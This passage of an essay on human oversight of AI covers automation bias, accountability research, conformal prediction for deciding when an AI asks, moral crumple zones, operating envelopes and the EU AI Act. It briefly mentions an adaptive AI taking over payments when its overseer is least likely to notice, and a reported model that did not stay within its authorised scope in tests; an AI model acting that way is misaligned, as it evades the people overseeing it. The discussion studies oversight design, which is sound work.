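Better performance doesn't give a person more control if the machine decides when to take over. Johnson distinguishes adaptive systems, in which the machine makes that change, from adaptable ones, in which the person does. Under high stress, people with adaptable systems used more active strategies and felt more confident. Johnson recommends a combination in which the system can act first but shows its current mode and its reason for changing, and lets the person quickly override it. If the system doesn't show its mode, the person may think it is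 still handling a task it has handed back. At the insurer, an adaptive AI would start making payments on the busiest days, when the officer is least likely to notice the change.

Adaptive systems might also preserve people's skills by regularly returning work to them, but this is largely untested. Only two of the studies tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

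An AI agent can hand a single decision back to a person by stopping to ask. The value of asking depends on whether the agent picks the cases it would get wrong. In the hypothetical figures below, each agent handles 1,000 claims and asks the officer about 200 of them, and she corrects 70% of the errors in those 200.

| Agent | Errors before she looks | Errors among its questions | Errors she corrects | Wrong payments |
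|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, asks mostly about the right claims | 100 | 80 | 56 | 44 |
| 90% accurate, asks at random | 100 | 20 | 14 | 86 |
| 94% accurate, asks only slightly better than at random | 60 | 20 | 14 | 46 |

The third agent is more accurate than the first, but customers do slightly worse with it, and the officer corrects only a quarter as many errors. A test of accuracy would rank the agents in the wrong order. An evaluator also needs to count how many errors each agent's questions miss and how many needless questions it asks. Needless questions do harm because people who approve one harmless request after another may stop reading them.

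Current coding agents can sometimes recognise when they should stop. Claude Code's classifier, for example, recognised most of the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. But an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may never issue a command that looks dangerous, so this result shows little about whether it would stop to ask what the user meant.

A statistical method called conformal prediction is a more principled way to decide when the AI should ask. Suppose the AI gives a probability to each of three answers: pay in full, pay in part, or refuse. The insurer runs it on past claims with known answers and finds the cut-off, say 20%, that the correct answer's probability reached in 90% of those claims. For each new claim, the AI lists every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the probabilities are 93%, 5% and 2%, only one answer is on the list, and the AI acts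 on it. If they are 55%, 38% and 7%, two answers are on the list, and the AI asks the officer to choose.

With enough past claims, the correct answer will be on the list about 90% of the time, so the AI will make a wrong decision on its own for at most about one claim in ten. A more capable AI can give shorter lists with the same guarantee and so ask less often. But the guarantee is an average over all claims, and it holds only while new claims resemble the old ones. If a gang invents a new kind of fraud, the AI may give "pay in full" a probability of 96% and pay all of the gang's claims without asking.

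## What being held to account does to human checking

A good explanation can make checking easier, and a well-chosen question can direct the check to the right claim, but the claims officer still needs a reason to check. Accountability gives her one, because she has more to lose from each error if an auditor may question a bad payment and a reprimand may follow.

With the 90% accurate AI, an uncaught error cost her 100, so a check saved her 7 on average but cost her 10. Suppose the insurer starts counting uncaught errors in her annual review, which raises her loss from each one to 150. A check now saves her 0.1 × 0.7 × 150 = 10.5, slightly more than the 10 it costs. She starts checking again, and the share of claims that end in error falls from 10% to 3%.

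The incentive is fragile, because it would disappear if a busy day raised the cost of a check to 11. The 150 is also an average penalty over all the errors she misses, including those nobody discovers. If the auditor finds only one bad payment in five, the penalty for each one found has to be 750 to keep that average. With a 99% accurate AI, it would have to be more than 7,100, and few employers can impose a penalty that large for one mistake.

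The insurer could instead ask her how she reviewed a claim, whether or not the payment was wrong. Let *a* be the chance that the auditor examines a claim and *S* her loss if it turns out that she skipped the check. Checking is then the cheaper option when

(1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* + *a*·*S* > *c*.

The new term doesn't shrink as the AI improves. With the 99% accurate AI and a loss of 100 per error, the first term is only 0.7. But if the auditor examines one claim in 20 and the checker loses 200 for each skipped check the auditor finds, the second term is 10, so she checks. However, checking such an accurate AI is worthwhile only when the loss per error is very large. She might also open every document without reading it if the auditor looks only at the log.

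### Who will ask, and when

Psychologists have found that people held to account often do something easier than taking the extra care this arithmetic assumes. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on many kinds of judgement and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and judge how people reached the decision instead of only how it turned out.

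Most of these conditions remove an easier way to satisfy the audience. An officer who knows her manager likes refusals can refuse more claims without studying them more carefully. If she learns only after a payment that she must defend it, she can't improve the decision, so she looks for reasons why it was right. If the auditor looks only at results, the officer can approve the 90% accurate AI's recommendations unread and nine in ten will look like good work, while a careful decision that turns out badly will count against her.

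The conformity problem also appears among professionals. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, found that accountability could lead people to emphasise information their audience would accept over the most accurate information. Hall's (2015) review of felt accountability lists other harmful results, including flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

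Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objects that people at work usually know their audience. They do usually know who it is, but an officer may know her auditor well and still not know what the auditor will think of a particular claim. An insurer removes that uncertainty if it rewards staff for agreeing with the AI.

Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability mainly reduces errors that people would avoid if they thought harder, and does little about errors that only training would prevent. In the checking rule, accountability raises *L*, but it raises *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, only if the officer already knows what a forged invoice looks like.

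### Pilots, students and automated aids

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied both forms of automation bias. They call it an omission error when a person misses a problem that an automated aid didn't report, and a commission error when a person follows the aid's wrong instruction.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that didn't involve accountability. In a simplified flight simulator, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and recommended responses. The instructions said that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were.

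The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it.

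Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students doing simulated flight tasks. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who were not. According to Wilkins, both omission and commission errors fell.

Omission errors come largely from lapses of attention, so their fall suggests that a higher stake can keep people's attention from drifting as well as change how much they choose to check. But a student in an experiment expects to explain herself after the session, while an officer's next audit may be months away. Wilkins notes that most such experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

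In *Automation bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators for their flying, so the experiment may have added little accountability. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern for both students and pilots. However, feelings of accountability can't be randomly assigned, so the pattern may arise because conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more.

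Accountability may help most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives a watchful person many errors to correct, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

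León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, tested 40 participants on a more cooperative task. People who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources with an AI partner and took longer. Wilkins's thesis, which describes an experiment of the same size and kind, says the researchers told the comparison group that they weren't collecting any data. That group may therefore have thought the game didn't matter, which is different from not having to explain oneself.

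Reminding people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check more thoroughly. *Check the box!*, a study of AI recommendations in hiring, distinguishes accountability from responsibility, which is the duty to do a task. People tend to feel less responsible for a task they share, even with a machine. In the study, participants who read about possible system errors checked more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility for the decision did not. A line on the officer's screen saying "You are responsible for this decision" doesn't create a forum that will ask her about the decision.

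Experiments that hold people to account for checking a current language model or AI agent are hard to find. The older results come from tasks where the right answer was usually on the screen. An officer held to account for checking an agent's 20-page report might read it properly, or might only keep a record that suggests she did.

### When following the AI is the safer mistake

Accountability can also make an officer defer to the AI. Suppose she checks a claim and thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI is wrong. If approving a wrong recommendation and overriding a correct one are equally bad for the insurer and its customers, she should overrule the AI. But if the auditor treats the first mistake as understandable and the second as serious, her penalty might be 150 for the first and 450 for the second.

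Following the AI would then cost her 0.7 × 150 = 105 on average, and overruling it 0.3 × 450 = 135. She approves a recommendation that she believes is probably wrong. In general, if *L*ₒ is her loss from a wrong override and *L*₁ her loss from wrongly following the AI, she overrules it only when her estimate of the chance that it is wrong exceeds

*L*ₒ / (*L*ₒ + *L*₁).

With equal losses, this is 50%, and with these numbers it is 75%.

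Her caution also makes checks less useful to her. If she corrects only the errors she is very sure about, the share she corrects might fall from 70% to 40%. A check would then save her 0.1 × 0.4 × 150 = 6, less than the 10 it costs. She would therefore stop checking again, because the insurer, which raised her stake to make her check, also punishes overrides more harshly.

Some experiments suggest that people judge disagreement with an AI more harshly. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants considered a doctor who accepted the advice less liable than one who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for the unusual dose did not similarly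 reduce how liable they considered the doctor.

Given these results, a doctor who wanted only to avoid liability would follow the AI when it recommends standard care, and would have no clear legal reason to resist it when it recommends nonstandard care. But every case in the experiment ended in harm, and participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear evidence and discuss it.

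Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. When the AI had found the problem, 73% sided with the patient over the brain bleed and 79% over the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, 50% and 64% did. Compared with a case without AI, participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the problem, but not clearly less likely if the AI had also missed it.

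A radiologist who knew these figures would hesitate to dismiss anything the AI flagged, which might save some patients and lead to needless tests for others. The experiment covered only missed disease. It doesn't show how much people would blame a radiologist who ordered a biopsy after a false alarm from the AI, so we can't tell whether overriding the AI is the more dangerous mistake overall. Blaming someone more for ignoring a good warning is reasonable, but it becomes a problem when the reviewer knows how the case ended and forgets how many of the AI's warnings were false.

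Deferring to an AI is easier to defend when its published accuracy is high. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who expect others to review their decisions pay closer attention to the cues they rely on, such as an algorithm's accuracy rate. Telling an auditor that the system is right 99% of the time sounds stronger than saying that a photograph looked odd, even though the odd photograph may be the better reason for the decision on a particular claim.

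### How much work developers hand over

People who have to answer for a result may also hand less of the work to the AI in the first place. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) examined this by surveying 448 developers at Microsoft. Developers rated how accountable they felt for various tasks and described what they did and didn't want AI to do over the next one to three years. Three language models sorted the developers' 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy. On a sample, the models' classifications agreed closely with those of two researchers.

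In 74% of the answers, developers wanted at least the right to approve the AI's work before it took effect.

The researchers predicted that developers would accept less autonomy for tasks where they felt more accountable. Overall, the data didn't support this. The estimated relationship was in the predicted direction but close to zero, and could easily be due to chance (β = −0.07, p = 0.28).

They then looked separately at two steps: letting the AI produce work instead of only making suggestions, and letting it decide without a required sign-off. The figures below are odds ratios for a rating one standard deviation higher. A value below 1 means developers with the higher rating were less willing to take the step.

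| Developer's rating of the task | Letting the AI produce work | Letting it decide without sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Feels accountable for it | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Identifies with it and enjoys it | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Finds it demanding | 0.97 | 1.20 |

Only the odds ratios of 0.82, 0.78 and 1.20 were statistically significant. If half of developers would let the AI produce work on a task, an odds ratio of 0.82 would lower that share to about 45%. One developer who wanted only suggestions from the AI during code review explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

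The evidence is weak for the clean division Choudhuri and colleagues draw, in which accountability affects whether developers let the AI act, while identity and workload affect whether they let it decide. The two estimates for accountability, 0.82 and 0.91, are close, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The significant one has a p-value of 0.027 in an analysis that tested many relationships. It is also a correlation, from one company, between how accountable developers feel and whether they want to let the AI act, so it can't show what would happen if a manager made them more accountable.

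The workload result may matter more in practice, since accountable people are often busy. Developers were more willing to give up the final decision on demanding tasks, which may be where their judgement is most useful. People who want to approve the AI's work may still not review it carefully.

Choudhuri and colleagues also warn of "deferred answerability". If the AI's work takes effect unless a developer objects, she may not look at it until something breaks. She is then answering for a known result, and Lerner and Tetlock expect people in that situation to defend what happened instead of thinking critically about it.

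### Radiologists who couldn't question the tool

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and determine the age of children's bones, and they were already answerable for their diagnoses before the tools arrived. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement without giving a reason, which left the radiologists less certain.

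Radiologists in one of the three departments consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of questioning a result by working out how it related to what they could see and already knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not question results this way, and did not use them in their final decisions.

Accountability can't explain this difference, because radiologists in all three departments had to answer for their diagnoses. The checking rule may explain it. If a tool gives a different answer without a reason, the radiologist has to examine the image again without knowing what to look for. That takes time, and she may still not find out whether she or the tool is right. If she has to defend the diagnosis, she can at least give reasons for her own reading.

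A field study of three departments can't establish that this was the cause, since the tools, tasks and staff all differed. It does show that accountable experts don't always defer to a capable AI. A radiologist who disregards the AI keeps full control of the diagnosis, but if the AI detected a tumour she missed, the patient gets no benefit from that finding.

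## How organisations match control to accountability

An insurer that punishes a claims officer for bad payments gives her a reason to check them, but not the time to read the file, access to the AI's evidence or a way to recover the money. Grote and colleagues build their theory on this difference between accountability and control. Control enables people to get good results from an AI, and accountability motivates them to use that control in the interests of others. Their theory predicts that risk rises when one party has control and another is held accountable.

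If the officer answers for payments she can't correct, her fear of a reprimand does not protect customers. If the software company never has to answer for wrongly refused claims, it has little reason to reduce them. These failures often occur together, because a party with control can shift blame to one without it. For example, a software contract could make the insurer's staff responsible for verifying every output.

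Suppose the developer could build a filter for misleading photographs for £200,000 a year, and it would prevent wrongful refusals that do £300,000 of harm. The filter is worth building. But if only officers and customers bear the harm, the developer has no reason to build it, and the officers can't build it themselves. Making the developer answer for half the harm wouldn't be enough, because it would have to spend £200,000 to avoid losing £150,000.

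The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. Grote and her co-authors cite research in which accountability caused people less stress when they had more control over their own work. That is a good reason to give accountable staff more control, but it doesn't show that they would make fewer errors. Lerner and Tetlock provide more direct evidence with their finding that accountability does little to reduce errors people don't know how to avoid.

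### Blaming the person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people are held responsible for outcomes they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Elish reports, citing US accident investigators' preliminary findings, that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. Uber's system had also disabled the car's original automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault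 and that the driver might face charges. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that the case ended five years later, when the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The driver might have braked if she had been watching the road. A video showed her looking down shortly before the impact, and police said she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs them to step in, and had decided which braking system would be active. Blaming her may have been fair, but it didn't address the decisions that made the car depend on her attention.

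The pilots in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, had far less control. In both crashes, the flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air crew's manual in the first crash didn't mention the software, so they could neither understand what it was doing nor predict that it would start again. By the second crash, pilots had better information about the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew knew to switch off the motor it was using. But they then couldn't turn the control wheel by hand at the speed they were flying, so they still lacked the influence to save the aircraft.

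US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Elish notes that this rule has stayed the same for decades, while software has taken over more of the flying. Certification can reinforce this mismatch between responsibility and control. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. An insurer could make the same mistake by testing only whether its AI refers doubtful claims to an officer. The AI would pass even if it sent her 200 claims in an hour, too many to review properly.

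Asking a person to confirm an action can also shift blame to them. In 2015, Tesla proposed that its cars would change lanes by themselves only after the driver approved this with the turn signal. The approval might make the lane change safer if the driver checked the mirrors first, but it would make the decision the driver's even if they didn't check.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about these accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the fault. The technicians also could tell that something was wrong only when patients complained of pain. After the 737 Max crashes, the manufacturer, Boeing, took blame too. In 2021, it agreed to pay more than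 $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the US regulator.

Elish therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly soon after a highly publicised accident. This is plausible, but it is based on a few well-known cases, which can't show how often operators take undue blame. She studies public perception rather than legal liability, although she thinks perception influences liability.

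### Moving accountability as users lose control

Grote and colleagues argue that who is accountable for an AI should depend on the kind of AI. They rank systems by "autonomous adaptivity", roughly how far a system learns and changes without human direction. As adaptivity increases, users lose control first and developers later. The table simplifies their scheme.

| AI system | Who can control its results | Who should answer for them |
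|---|---|---|
| Simple, explainable, and leaves the final decision to the user | Users | Users, while developers answer for whether the system works and gives users the means of control |
| Complex, but no longer learning | Developers in part, by limiting its use; users in part at best | Developers |
| Complex, and still learning from new data | Developers in part, by testing, monitoring and restricting it | Developers if they can keep that partial control, and otherwise their senior management |

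Accountability should shift to users only if they have an explainable system, the means to correct it and enough time to do so, and if the organisation doesn't punish them for overriding it. The insurer in the previous section, which penalised wrong overrides three times as heavily as wrong approvals, would fail the last condition even if its AI were perfectly transparent.

Developers can regain some control by freezing a system, which means stopping it from learning once it is accurate enough. Because the AI no longer changes, what the officer learns about its weaknesses stays true, but it can't adapt to a new kind of fraud until somebody retrains it.

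Developers can also choose a less capable technique. Teams building a conversational "socialbot" for Amazon's Alexa mostly used scripted rules instead of large language models, according to a study by Jain that Grote and colleagues cite. The teams knew the bot had to be engaging and stay within socially acceptable limits, and scripts let them control what it might say. Grote and colleagues interpret this as developers giving up capability because they felt accountable for the result. The teams may also have found that the language models of the time were worse at conversation.

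Under the theory, senior managers are accountable for the most opaque systems because they control the release date, the testing budget and whether a worried engineer can delay a launch, even though they usually understand the software less well than the developers do. Grote and her co-authors give the example of a key safety researcher who left OpenAI just days after it launched its GPT-4o model in 2024. If managers push developers beyond what the developers can control, the managers are accountable for the consequences. They are also accountable for how staff use their remaining control. For example, an officer who can't judge an AI's recommendations might still be able to choose which claims to send it, and could send only those that make her own figures look good.

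I think the ranking combines whether a system is still learning with how well people understand it, and these don't always go together in today's AI agents. A language model can be frozen and still be so complex that its developers can't predict what it will do with an unusual request. It belongs in the second row because it has stopped learning, but in the third because of how little anyone understands it. The scheme also barely covers how much autonomy the AI is granted. The officer has more control over an opaque model that recommends payments than over the same model when it makes them, so the insurer should know what the AI is allowed to do before deciding who is accountable.

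### Operating envelopes

Factories often use stripes on the floor to mark the area a robot arm can reach. Workers stay outside the stripes, so the robot doesn't have to recognise people and move around them. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, proposes treating opaque AI similarly. People would constrain what the AI can do instead of demanding an explanation of how it reasons.

Organisations can restrict the situations in which the AI works, the data it learns from, the inputs it receives, the outputs it can produce and the purposes it serves. A face recognition system might accept only photographs taken in good light, and a self-driving car might be unable to exceed the speed limit. Ashby's law explains why this envelope of restrictions helps, since it reduces the variety of situations that the AI has to deal with. The AI that drafted counter-offers instead gave the officer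 more responses to match the variety of overcharges.

Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied envelopes at the Danish Business Authority, which runs the country's business register. One of the agency's models checked whether documents had a signature. When an outside evaluator gave the model a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. The model was trained only on black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The agency added a filter that removes images that aren't documents before they reach the model.

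The agency also decided against models that keep learning while in use. Its data scientists retrain each model from time to time with the case workers, the officials who handle the companies' files. Case workers can change the threshold at which some models raise a warning, or mute a model. A case worker also verifies every decision that a customer-facing model suggests.

The agency divides accountability in a similar way. Its machine learning team is accountable for the prototype, case workers for whether the model gives correct results, and outside contractors for technical maintenance. A steering committee decides which models go into use. This is close to what Grote and colleagues recommend, because the case workers can influence the results they are accountable for.

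The signature model is a neural network whose reasoning is hard to follow, but this matters little because a case worker can look at the page and see whether it is signed. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, he can point to the missing signature. A model that estimated fraud risk would be much harder to supervise this way. One case worker recalled that many bakeries had once committed fraud, but that looking for bakeries no longer made sense because the fraud had moved to other trades. An envelope doesn't protect against such a change, because the new cases may look like ordinary inputs.

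The study is better evidence that an organisation can run such a system than that the system reduces errors. The researchers chose the agency partly because it was committed to explainable AI. One of them had worked there as a consultant, and the agency paid half the cost of his doctoral position. They relied mainly on interviews and observation to describe what staff did and why, but interviews can't establish how many mistakes the envelopes prevented. Envelopes also don't help people understand the model. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2025) addresses that problem through case studies of how organisations learn more about opaque AI.

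### Negotiating who will answer

Developers, users and managers still have to agree on who controls what and who answers for it. Grote and her co-authors think these groups are most likely to succeed if they set the rules together, instead of leaving them to one dominant firm, and if they look for solutions that benefit them all. The alternative is that each group tries to get as much control and as little accountability as possible.

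The photograph filter can illustrate a joint gain. Suppose the developer, the insurer and a company that supplies training data must each answer for £100,000 of the £300,000 of harm. None of them would spend £200,000 alone to save £100,000. If they split the cost, each pays about £67,000 to save £100,000, and all three are better off. Grote and colleagues also give a real example in which researchers and a public health agency developed a tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts. After long consultation, they chose a model that everyone involved could understand over a far more complex one that was slightly more accurate.

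This kind of bargaining is much less promising when the people who suffer the harm aren't part of it. If half of the £300,000 falls on customers who never complain, the three companies together answer for only £150,000, so they gain by agreeing not to build the filter. Grote and her co-authors include such people only indirectly, by assuming that a good match between control and accountability will benefit them too.

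Unequal power causes a similar problem, as two of their own examples show. They describe how Tesla frustrated the US road safety regulator's attempts to learn exactly how its Autopilot worked, and how Uber refused to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers. They hope powerful companies will accept accountability as a shared norm once those companies see that it reduces their risks. That may happen where an accident would badly damage a company's reputation. But a company that profits from secrecy and expects no accident has little reason to adopt the norm.

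The theory consists of six propositions for other researchers to test, and the paper presents no data of its own. The first proposition, that people with the means and the motive to avoid harm will reduce risk, is hard to dispute because it is close to true by definition. The claims about negotiation are the ones that could turn out to be false. Grote and colleagues acknowledge leaving out market pressure and legal requirements, either of which could easily decide how a negotiation ends.

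RAND gives organisations almost the opposite advice about who should answer. It recommends that one named person, "not a committee", answer for how each AI system performs and for whatever goes wrong, so that an auditor always knows whom to question. This works only if that person also has the authority to delay a release, change the training data or switch the system off. Otherwise the organisation has made them a moral crumple zone, who will take the blame for failures they couldn't control.

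### Laws that require human oversight

A team leader at the Danish agency told Asatiani and colleagues that the agency has to document in court why it forcibly dissolved a company. Because a person always takes part in the decision, the law requires only that the agency present that person's decision. He wanted to be able to explain the AI's contribution as well, but a less conscientious agency could leave it out.

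In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement may then do harm by legitimising flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can point critics to the human reviewer, and both the agency and the software vendor can avoid responsibility for their own choices. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before they ask for public approval.

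Much of the evidence against human oversight arguably comes from badly designed oversight. The testers who rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands were answering one approval request after another. By contrast, a Danish case worker checking for a signature has an easy question that he can answer by looking at the page. People may oversee an AI quite well if someone selects the right cases for them, gives them time and makes the answers possible to check.

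This reply means that governments needn't give up on human reviewers altogether, but it doesn't refute Green, who already asks for evidence that oversight works. Governments could require agencies to plant errors, count how many the reviewers catch and publish the result. For some systems, reviewers would catch few of the errors, and their signatures should then not count in the system's defence.

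Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a position between the two. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
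- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The Act requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It also requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore gives each party duties for what it controls, much as Grote and colleagues recommend.

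Most of these requirements concern effective control and not just formal authority, which makes them better than a rule that a human must approve each decision. But Article 14 requires only that people be able to oversee the system, and doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. Its provision on automation bias also looks weak, because an officer can know about the bias and still be too busy to open the file.

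These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act's list includes setting prices for life and health insurance but not handling motor claims, so Article 14 probably wouldn't protect the claims officer or her customers even after the duties apply.

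### Permitting less than the AI can do

An organisation can't decide just once who answers for an AI. Raisch and Krakowski (2021) explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*. They argue that companies can't keep automation, in which machines take over a task, separate from augmentation, in which people work closely with machines, because each leads to the other. They call this the automation-augmentation paradox. Their argument contradicts management books, which often advise companies to choose augmentation over automation.

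In the claims office, the officer might spend a year correcting the AI's estimates. Her corrections show that windscreen claims follow a simple pattern, so the insurer automates them. She then works with the AI on harder claims, until some of those become routine too. Later a new fraud appears among the windscreen claims, and the insurer needs people to work on them again. Nobody in the office may remember how if the insurer automated too eagerly. But insisting on augmentation everywhere would have meant paying people for years to approve claims that needed no approval.

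Raisch and Krakowski's argument is conceptual, like that of Grote and her co-authors, and they don't measure how quickly augmentation turns into automation. But their argument has a practical consequence for accountability. The officer may have agreed to answer for windscreen claims when she was estimating them herself. Once the insurer automates them, it has to transfer that duty from her to whoever sets the rules for automatic payment.

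*Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from staff at ExxonMobil, distinguishes what an agent can do from what it may do and includes a procedure for deciding how much autonomy to allow it. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability on a five-level scale, and that rating sets the highest level of autonomy they may consider. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down one level and ask again. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, where the agent does only single tasks that a person starts, the organisation has to redesign the system before deploying it.

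An organisation should never give an agent more autonomy than it is prepared to be accountable for. At the middle level of autonomy, people approve the agent's actions or can reverse them, so a failure is an unwanted action that someone may still be able to undo. One level up, people set the goals and limits beforehand, and most failures come from design errors. At the top level, the organisation has delegated the authority to decide, and a failure indicates bad governance. Accountability moves away from the person using the AI as their control shrinks, as in the theory of Grote and colleagues.

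The paper describes two deployed systems that each run one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job alone, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down an oil well.

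The second example also exposes a weakness in limiting an AI to advice, which keeps a person in control only if she can tell good advice from bad. The paper says that a flawed recommendation is something "a human reviewer can catch", so accountability stays with that person, although a few lines earlier it says that nobody can independently verify the system's outputs against external facts. The engineers' expert judgement and automatic checks may be enough, but the paper doesn't report how many errors the engineers catch and hasn't yet evaluated the framework.

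An organisation that sets its own cap may set it too high. A company may willingly accept accountability for harm to other people if it expects small penalties, or none. The cap would then rise even though nobody has gained any control over the agent. A regulator could prevent this by making the penalties large enough, or by setting the cap itself.

OpenAI made two decisions in 2026 that fit the idea of a cap. It suspended internal use of a long-horizon model, one built to work for long periods without a person, until it had improved its controls. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held both models back because it couldn't rely on its limits on what they did, not because they were too weak to be useful.

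Grote and her co-authors argue that senior management should decide whether to release a model, since users can't restrain one that its own developers struggle to keep within bounds. Giving up a planned release is costly, so OpenAI's decisions to do so are some evidence that a leading developer will sometimes put control before capability. They are weaker evidence of accountability, because OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and can decide for itself when the controls are good enough. An outside forum could question that judgement only if it could see the tests.
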